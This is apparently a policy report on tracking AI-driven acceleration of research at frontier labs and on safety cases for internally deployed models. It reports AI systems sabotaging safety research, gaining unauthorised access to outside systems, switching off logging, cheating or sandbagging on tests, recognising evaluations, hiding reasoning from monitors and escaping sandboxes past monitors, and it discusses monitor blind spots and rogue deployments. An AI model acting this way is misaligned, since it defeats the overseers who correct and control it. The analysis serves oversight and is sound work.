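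Code output is more objective but harder to interpret. Thomas Kwa, of METR, argued in July that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code implies that its researchers individually get more than twice as much done. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that the other work isn't such a strict bottleneck. But the argument holds only if the extra code is worth having. A reader replied that easier coding lets people test more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues also disagree with him.

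Nobody can observe the progress multiplier directly, because that would require knowing how fast the same company would have moved without AI. A controlled trial can compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks, but such trials are expensive and their results depend on which tasks the organisers pick. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that even testing models alone is becoming harder.

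Governments could also track how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed test score. If the usual rate of improvement doubles, research may have doubled in speed. But a company could appear to have sped up its research when it had mostly bought or generated better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold, while better model design improved it only 3.7-fold.

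Because each indicator can mislead in its own way, Chan and colleagues recommend reading them together. If Tern were choosing more of Larkfield's experiments and reviewers were also finding more defects in its work, that would be much more worrying than either change alone. No one has settled how high any of these numbers can safely go. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures on their agents' work and on how often people intervene, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has proposed levels at which the figures would trigger limits.

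### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much AI development has sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

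This estimate covers overall progress, whereas the multiplier in *AI 2027* covers only algorithms. It can be roughly converted if algorithms normally supply half of all progress, as that scenario assumes. If the old rate of progress was 1, algorithms contributed 0.5. The new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, or 0.8. If people alone would still contribute 0.5, AI has raised algorithmic progress from 0.5 to 1.3, a multiplier of 2.6. If the remaining 0.2 of the increase came from people finding better algorithms, the multiplier is 1.5 divided by 0.7, or about 2.1. Both figures are higher than Anthropic's August statement suggested, and not far below the 3 that the fictional OpenBrain reaches in January 2027. But both depend on METR's uncertain estimate, whose range of 1.3 to 3 becomes a multiplier of 1.5 to 4.2 by the first method.

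METR relied heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. In *dprkay's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew the chart and found that a single large jump with the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well.

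Whether an acceleration is detected can also depend on the choice of index. When Epoch AI studied an earlier acceleration, around the arrival of reasoning models, one of its four measures showed none. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not been training for such conditions.

Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the review, thinks Anthropic has already met the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating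 AI research right now*).

When the estimated speedup ranges from 1.3 to 3, evaluators can argue for months about whether it has reached a threshold of 2. A regulator would have to decide in advance whether to act when the speedup might have reached the threshold or only when it almost certainly had. On METR's figures, the first rule would already require action, and the second might not for some time.

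Outsiders can't easily check METR's work either. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, among the findings a government would most want to examine in full.

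### OpenAI's loss record

OpenAI has volunteered a different measure, which covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers measure how well it predicts with a quantity called loss. They show the model text that it hasn't seen before, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words). If the model gave probability *p*<sub>i</sub> to the token that came next at position *i*, its loss over *N* tokens is

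−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>i</sub>

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity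 fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

Such a sharp change might mean that AI had begun to speed up the research, or it might reflect a backlog of delayed improvements arriving together. On LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Both explanations could be true, and OpenAI could help outsiders separate them by disclosing when it trained each model and with how much computing power. A regulator with the authority to request these figures would learn more than anyone can from the chart alone.

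The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and that this affects the scores. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

A more serious problem is that loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning. The loss of OpenAI's models hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model with roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index, and o3 scored 149. A government that tracked only loss would have missed most of the progress from 2023 to late 2025.

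### A limit based on perplexity

Besides using the measure for tracking, Pachocki proposes that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross each one until they have reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes his company's loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Kaplan agrees that companies must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and he values loss as a research tool because it helps forecast how strong a model will be. But he finds it seriously flawed as the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes models capable and companies could game it. He also argues that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has alignment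 problems of its own.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), forecasters behind *AI 2027*, are more favourable. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, they would support the limit in its current form if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They give a deliberately silly example of gaming, in which a model never uses the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but it would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would be classed as very weak. Auditors would spot this at once, but they would have more trouble if a company changed its training objective or its tokens for reasons that might be innocent. Larsen and colleagues therefore think auditors would need to read the training algorithms and the data.

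Larsen and colleagues worry that under the limit on loss, unused algorithms would pile up until somebody broke the agreement, as Davidson worries they would under Plan A. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for reinforcement learning alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a company could finish automating its research while loss stayed at the limit.

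If a government only wants to know what is happening, perplexity is more useful than Kaplan's criticisms might suggest. A company has much more to gain from gaming a number that decides whether it may train its next model than from gaming one that officials only record. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the companies, which would make them somewhat easier to compare. Officials would still need a separate measure of what reinforcement learning adds.

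### How out of date a report would be

A government that collects the right figures may still get them too late. If the multiplier on research speed stays constant, a quarterly report covers three months of ordinary algorithmic progress at a multiplier of 1, nine months at 3 and 30 months at 10. This calculation leaves out growth in computing power and assumes that research doesn't run into diminishing returns. It also ignores the time it takes to write the report. If that takes a month, a change on the first day of the quarter is four months old when officials read about it. At a multiplier of 10, the company has made 40 months of ordinary progress by then.

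The table compares other delays. The last column uses a multiplier of 50, which the fictional company OpenBrain reaches in September 2027. This is far above any multiplier on record.

| Delay before officials hear | At 1 | At 3 | At 10 | At 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day, from an inspector on site | 1 day | 3 days | 10 days | 50 days |
| 72 hours, from an urgent report | 3 days | 9 days | 30 days | 5 months |
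| 15 days, from a slower incident report | 15 days | 45 days | 5 months | 2 years |
| Three months, from a quarterly report | 3 months | 9 months | 30 months | 12½ years |

If Anthropic's multiplier is between 2.1 and 2.6, a quarterly report covers six to eight months of ordinary progress. That is tolerable, since regulators of other industries often work with older figures. At a multiplier of 10, a government would need a report about every three weeks to stay equally well informed. The multiplier could also change between reports. If it rose steadily from 3 to 10 during one quarter, the company would make nearly 20 months of ordinary progress, and officials would have had no reason to expect it from the previous report.

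Reports triggered by an event are faster. Two federal bills introduced in 2026 would require such reports for internal models, according to the Institute for Progress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would give a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. The second bill's trigger is much closer to what a government needs to know, but Anthropic and OpenAI have arguably had such models for months, and it is hard to say exactly when they first did. A gradual change like this might not trigger a report that depends on a specific event.

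Numerical thresholds would make better triggers because nobody would have to decide whether an acceleration was "material". A company might have to report within 72 hours if agents' share of its internal computing power rose by ten percentage points in a month, or if the share of training-code changes that people review fell by the same amount. The exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, and a company could avoid reporting by staying just within them.

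An inspector who works inside the company can notice things that no trigger covers, such as researchers no longer understanding why an experiment worked. The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main body for testing AI, to place staff inside frontier companies to follow their major projects and internal deployments. Judging by METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, each company might need a team of two and a half, or 15 people across six companies. They could read only a small fraction of what the agents produced, and they would depend on the company to show them where to look. Quarterly figures and triggers would help, because an inspector who knows that review fell sharply in one team can ask that team why.

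### Authority to demand the figures

Most of what outsiders know about automated research at American companies is what the companies volunteer. The Institute for Progress finds that companies have almost no legal duty to disclose capability figures or how they automate their research, and the summaries of risk from internal use under state laws needn't include this information. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord includes independent audits, and President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the commitments are voluntary, so a company could stop honouring them when its figures became alarming.

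The Institute for Progress would have Congress require companies to disclose how they manage risk, report incidents and publish the principles they train their models to follow, but it would leave publication of the indicators of capability and automation voluntary. It hopes that employees and industry bodies will revive the openness of 2020, when OpenAI published detailed information about how it had built GPT-3. That seems too hopeful, because publishing GPT-3's design didn't reveal how close OpenAI was to replacing its own researchers, and the institute itself says that companies still keep much of the crucial information private.

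Chan and colleagues propose that governments set up confidential reporting for four metrics: how far AI is involved in high-stakes decisions, how often it tries to subvert research, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research budgets they spend on computing. They suggest that governments might receive only industry-wide totals, which would protect companies' secrets but could hide a large change at one company. If five equally large companies each used 40% of their computing power internally and one of them went to 80%, the industry figure would rise only to 48%. A regulator should see each company's figures, even if it publishes only the total.

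Congress could also demand information itself. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh proposes a Joint Select Committee on AGI. For two years, the best-informed members of both houses would investigate what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare for very rapid progress. The committee could hold hearings, subpoena company leaders, obtain confidential information and hire specialist staff. Marsh thinks the existing committees that might do this work are too large and overburdened, and that few members know enough about the subject.

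Subpoenas are slow, so the committee wouldn't solve the timing problem. It would be better at settling disputes over questions such as what caused the break in OpenAI's loss record or what Anthropic redacted from METR's report. It would also give people outside the executive branch access to the answers. The two-year limit makes the committee easier to create, but it could expire shortly before the acceleration it was meant to investigate. Congress would then have to renew it while wealthy companies lobbied against it.

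Marsh thinks the government could probably already use the Defense Production Act, which lets it collect information from industry, to build a register of AI chips and their owners. The register would show how many chips a company had but not what it did with them. Officials could still use it to check a company's reported figures, since the computing power the company accounts for shouldn't be much less than its chips can supply.

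### Staff who can interpret them

The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and had earlier recommended 184 staff. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested between $50 million and $100 million. With 184 staff, $84 million would be about $457,000 per employee, which would also have to cover tests, computing power and outside contracts. The Institute for Progress calls this a minimum and expects a real response to automated research to cost much more. It thinks CAISI's autonomy matters more than its size, and would give it a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet.

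The institute also wants CAISI to prepare for a rise in these numbers by writing guidelines with the companies and outside evaluators. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research requires and what level of risk should lead a company to move people and computing power to safety work. Other agencies would keep narrower jobs. For instance, the National Security Agency would help companies with security, while intelligence agencies would watch for signs of automated research in China. Without that information about China, a government could misjudge whether it was safe to slow down its own companies, even if it knew a great deal about them.

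Hiring will be difficult. Marsh writes that federal salaries are low even compared with what AI specialists earn at nonprofits, and that capable people won't come if the government insists on political loyalty or puts them under managers who don't understand AI. He suggests borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits that would keep paying most of their salaries, creating a reserve corps of specialists, and putting the best people in small teams with broad responsibilities. Borrowed staff could start within weeks, but they would also leave, and a government needs some people who stay long enough to remember what a company claimed two years earlier.

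### Burden, leaks and misuse

Companies will complain about the burden of reporting, which differs greatly from one indicator to another. Chan and colleagues regard headcount, the division of computing power and computing's share of spending as relatively straightforward to report, while reviewing past work to count missed defects takes the most effort. Software that tracks how researchers spend their time also raises privacy concerns. A regulator could begin with the figures that are easiest to report and request the more demanding ones only from companies whose initial figures were changing quickly.

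Leaks are a more serious objection. A government database of every company's research figures would attract spies, and an inspector who sat in on research meetings would learn ideas that are very valuable to competitors. The indicators are much less sensitive than the methods behind them. A rival can't train a better model by learning that Anthropic's staff review 60% of its training code, though it may decide to work faster. OpenAI evidently judged that it could publish its loss record without serious harm. The objection applies more strongly to inspectors, because they would be useful for knowing what the figures leave out. They would need security clearances and a long ban on working for competitors, which would make them harder to recruit.

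Inspectors may also come to see things as the company does, because they would work beside its staff every day and might hope to earn several times their government salary there later. METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, apart from free use of the company's models. The government could similarly pay its inspectors itself, and move them between companies every year or so. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to sign contracts with frontier companies, for example to subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. This would make capture more likely, because an agency that funded a company's safety work would find it awkward to report that the work was failing. A different office should sign those contracts.

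Finally, a president could misuse what the government learned. Officials who knew which company was ahead, and by how much, could tell which one to pressure or take over. Marsh accepts that bringing more AI specialists into government could help the executive branch gain unilateral control of the industry. He considers this a minor drawback because he thinks the United States is fairly resistant to coups and much of the danger of concentrated power comes from company leaders acting in secret.

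Kokotajlo worried that a company and the White House would together keep the company's automated AI research secret. An office that answers only to the president would make that secrecy easier, while sending the same reports at the same time to a congressional committee, including its members from the opposing party, would make it harder to maintain. The committee would need to know only how quickly the research was moving and how much of it people still understood, not how any algorithm worked.

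## Safety cases for internally deployed models

Officials may know that a company's research has doubled in speed and still not know whether the company should let its newest model do that research. Several proposals would therefore require the company to make a safety case, which is an argument that this use is acceptably safe. The regulator wouldn't first have to prove that the model is dangerous.

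### Nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft

British nuclear operators must keep a safety case for every stage of a plant's life, from design to decommissioning. The offshore oil industry followed after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988. Since the 1990s, the operator of a platform in British waters has had to set out that platform's major hazards and how it controls them, and it can't start work until the regulator accepts the safety case. Air traffic services and military aircraft have safety cases too.

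A safety case begins with a top claim, for example that an offshore platform's crew would survive a gas leak. The operator divides this into sub-claims, such as that detectors would find the leak within seconds and that the crew could reach the lifeboats through smoke. Each sub-claim needs its own evidence, such as test results, calculations or maintenance records. A good case also lists known weaknesses, perhaps that nobody has tested the detectors in extreme cold. Critics can then dispute a particular step instead of arguing about whether the platform seems safe.

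*Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sorts the usual arguments that an AI model is safe into three kinds. An inability argument holds that the model couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried, a control argument that safeguards would stop it, and a trustworthiness argument that it wouldn't try. The paper adds a fourth kind, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of other AI systems that they have good reason to trust.

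### A safety case for Tern

The fictional company Larkfield wants to keep using its research agent, Tern. The top claim in its safety case might be that using Tern for research over the next three months, with its present permissions, carries a very low risk that Tern will secretly weaken the safety training of Larkfield's next model. The claim covers only one use, period and harm, so theft of the weights and misuse by staff would need separate cases.

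| Sub-claim | Argument | Evidence | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tern can't reliably carry out such sabotage. | Inability | Told to try in a sealed copy of Larkfield's systems, Tern succeeded in 3 of 100 attempts. | Tern may have held back, or the testers may have instructed it badly. |
| Monitors and reviewers would catch it. | Control | They caught 90 of 100 acts of sabotage that testers planted. | No human read 1,140 of last quarter's changes to the training code. |
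| Tern wouldn't try. | Trustworthiness | Tern did 3,000 test tasks without any sabotage. | Tern may recognise tests, and it once switched off a logging tool. |

Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 5% chance that Tern is inclined to try. If the three sub-claims are independent, the chance that a single attempt happens, works and goes unnoticed is 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.10, or 0.015%. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic similarly treats risk as the probability of misalignment times the harm expected if it occurs times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Mowshowitz accepts this as an accounting identity but doesn't know how anyone would measure the terms.

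The inability argument fails first, because Larkfield is trying to improve the same skills that sabotage requires. Both a good research agent and a good saboteur have to understand training code and carry out long plans without mistakes. If the next version of Tern succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold to 0.3%. The control argument also weakens, because a more capable model can hide its work better and writes more code than people can read. If monitors and reviewers miss 40 planted acts instead of 10, the risk reaches 1.2%, 80 times the original risk. The safety case then depends mostly on the 5% figure, which was a guess.

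The 3,000 clean tests are weaker evidence for that guess than they seem. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, which here is one task in a thousand. If Tern does 50,000 real tasks in a quarter, up to 50 of them could involve sabotage without contradicting the tests. This bound also assumes that Tern behaves the same way on real tasks as it does in tests.

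### Publish, review or approve

People who call for safety cases may want different things. If the law only required Larkfield to publish its case, the company could keep using Tern whatever readers thought of the case. If the law required outside review, people who had seen the full evidence would judge the case, but Larkfield could still ignore their verdict. Only an approval rule would prevent Larkfield from starting or continuing to use Tern until somebody accepted the case.

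In their 2024 proposal for the Foundation for American Innovation, Kokotajlo and Ball asked only that companies publish their safety cases, and they set a fairly modest standard for them. Ideally a company would explain how its models will pursue their intended goals, but justifying its belief that they won't cause a catastrophe would be enough.

AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's own group, has a more demanding long-term aim. *What you can do about AI 2027* describes a world ready for an intelligence explosion, in which companies would have to argue either that their AIs aren't working against them or that the AIs couldn't set the world on a catastrophic path even if they were. Governments, academics and the public would examine each safety case closely, and a company whose case wasn't strong enough would not develop or deploy better AI. The United States and China would coordinate so that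 nobody built models without a strong case. The proposal leaves open who decides whether a case is strong enough, and an approval rule would provide little oversight if that person worked for the company.

OpenAI has moved towards a rule of this kind for development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A month earlier, it had paused its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*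 (2026).

The pause shows that a company will sometimes stop without a regulator's order. But OpenAI could also decide for itself when to resume. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 rulebook that OpenAI was rewriting in August, a model in the highest risk category needs safeguards during development even if the company never plans to release it. An internal group recommends the safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

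Approval rules discourage companies from admitting weaknesses in their safety cases, a drawback that supporters of these rules don't always mention. A company that only has to publish its safety case can be candid about weak steps in the argument. But if a regulator can halt a training run worth billions of dollars, each weakness the company admits might delay it by months, so its lawyers will want to disclose fewer. The regulator would need staff who could find the undisclosed weaknesses themselves.

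### What companies and reviewers have produced

The nearest thing to a complete safety case for a frontier model came from Anthropic in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of Claude Opus 4 taking misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report and endorsed the rating, though they doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Partly because of the exercise, Anthropic changed how it trained models to make their written reasoning easier to monitor.

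Bowman and colleagues avoided the term "safety case" because they were estimating the risk, not arguing that it was below an agreed limit. This was honest, but without a limit no estimate could have counted as a failure. The work was also slow. It described the risks in summer 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said in the full document that its conclusions did not cover two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Its evidence was most reassuring about harms that would require a model to work reliably for a long time without detection. That reassurance rested largely on the models being unable to do this, so it was bound to weaken as later models became more capable.

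Anthropic wrote a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The *Sabotage Risk Report* relied on experience with earlier models, an assessment of the new model's alignment, and an argument that the model couldn't undermine that assessment. METR (2026) read an unredacted version and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It considered several sub-claims weak without more analysis, and it knew of minor misbehaviour that the alignment assessment had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers of a model that is only used inside the company don't have evidence from public use, and they have to judge the model before staff have used it much.

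The inability argument was short of evidence by then. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. But the model had reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to misbehave without leaving evidence. As Mowshowitz points out, Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if this one did. Anthropic also lists as a limitation of its case that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

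Another step in the argument is that a model trying to do serious harm from inside the company would probably have to try more than once, and that staff would catch at least one attempt. If monitors catch 60% of attempts, the chance that they miss five in a row is 0.4<sup>5</sup>, or about 1%. But that figure is right only if the misses are independent. If the same blind spot could hide all five attempts, the chance of missing them all could be as high as 40%, the same as the chance of missing one. Mowshowitz also doubts that staff would recognise a serious attempt among the lesser misbehaviour they already tolerate.

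Mowshowitz is just as sceptical of Anthropic's claim to have thought of enough dangers. Anthropic's report considers eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to catastrophe, from holding back effort on safety research to undermining decisions in a major government. He thinks the list is useful, but that preparing for these eight shows little about how the company would cope with a danger it hadn't thought of. He would trust the exercise more if some of the eight had come as a surprise.

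Anthropic's overall rating in August was "low" rather than "very low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company more uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The company missed one of them when it first searched its records. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The later search suggests that such incidents are rare, but the company had held the evidence for months without noticing it, which weakens any safety case that depends on people reading the logs.

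Outside reviewers also get very different amounts of access. For the August report's section on automated research, METR saw a private version and a great deal of other internal data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the section on misalignment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors, had the power to request an external review but hadn't used it.

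METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. METR studied the companies' internal models and could also read the models' raw reasoning. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months, so its main reassurance was another inability argument that would probably not hold for long.

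The study assessed companies rather than particular models, which suits internal deployment because the assessment doesn't have to wait for a model's release. None of the four companies could veto the published report, but any of them could have withdrawn partway through without the public learning of it. METR also admits that wanting to keep good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements. METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

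In November 2026 Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at "low" for Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed, but complained that such ratings are ultimately based on "vibes". By his account, the company gathers a lot of data, finds that the scores are a bit higher than last time, and then decides whether they are too high. He wants it to state beforehand what score would be too high. METR (2026) thought that Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before publication, and METR had made its observations on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the summary came out.

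### Models that suspect a test

The argument that Tern is trustworthy depends on tests that Tern might recognise as tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has found that models now commonly recognise when they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

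A model that suspects a test may or may not behave better because of it, and a company that can't tell should put less weight on good results. If Tern suspected a test in 96% of its 3,000 tasks, only 120 remain in which it didn't. The most cautious approach is to count only those 120, in which case the tests rule out only a sabotage rate above 2.5%, 25 times the earlier figure. The right discount is probably smaller, though nobody knows by how much.

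A model that thinks it is in a test may also behave worse. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluators had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Teaching models to treat every situation as real might make them safer in such cases, but testers still wouldn't know whether the models believed the situation was real.

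AISI has also tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, and its outputs were significantly more likely to misrepresent its reasoning. Opus 4.7 didn't seem to have either problem. AISI warned that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and that the models might have recognised them as tests.

Capability tests have different problems. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Cheating can make a model appear to have a skill it lacks, which would make an inability argument look weaker than it is. Deliberate underperformance would have the opposite effect. Models also increasingly help prepare the tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that developers used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex to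 debug the systems that evaluated them.

### Reasoning that monitors can't read

Control arguments for current models depend heavily on the models' written reasoning. A model working on a hard problem usually writes out its reasoning first, and another model checks it for signs of trouble. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI researchers interviewed 25 experts and warned in May that oversight could erode (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, *Loss of Oversight*). By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

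One of these properties is that models need to write out their working. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without doing so. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about six, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

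AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to limit what a model can reach. In the weakest of these, a monitor with access only to the models' actions missed escapes by recent models more often than escapes by older ones. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend toward more missed escapes will reverse by itself.

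These results bear on the first claim in Anthropic's August report. According to Mowshowitz, the company's evidence that its models lacked strong covert capabilities included their poor performance at reasoning without writing it down. The 40-minute result comes from an OpenAI model, and solving a competition problem silently is much easier than silently planning months of sabotage. Still, the jump from six minutes to 40 suggests that this evidence can go out of date between risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

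OpenAI calls monitorability a core pillar of its safety cases and expects it to decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give models more control over what they write. They consider their measures of both abilities imperfect, but if their findings are right, the ordinary ways of making a model more capable also make it harder to monitor. A limit on how low perplexity can go might slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but if companies responded with more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan expects, their models might get better at controlling what monitors see.

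### The Nimrod

A safety case can also fail because nobody takes it seriously. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had finished the Nimrod's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the Nimrod Review, found in 2009 that the case was riddled with errors and had become a paper exercise. BAE Systems had left roughly 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", but the Ministry of Defence and its independent adviser accepted the case. Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than thirty years.

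The Nimrod's thirty-year record misled people about the aircraft's safety, and AI companies could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic argues partly from its experience with earlier models, and METR's confidence in Opus 4.6 rested partly on a few weeks without a disaster. This is reasonable evidence, but a few weeks is a much shorter record than the Nimrod's. A later model may also differ from its predecessors more than an aircraft changes over its years in service.

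Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and easier to understand, have people who knew the aircraft write them, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody assumed in advance that the aircraft was safe. Anthropic's staff write their own reports and call them risk reports, though 186 pages is not short. The company also publishes most of what it writes, so critics such as Mowshowitz can go through it claim by claim, a check the Nimrod's safety case didn't have. A regulator could add to this scrutiny by paying a separate team to attack each case and judging that team on the flaws it found.

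### Short timelines

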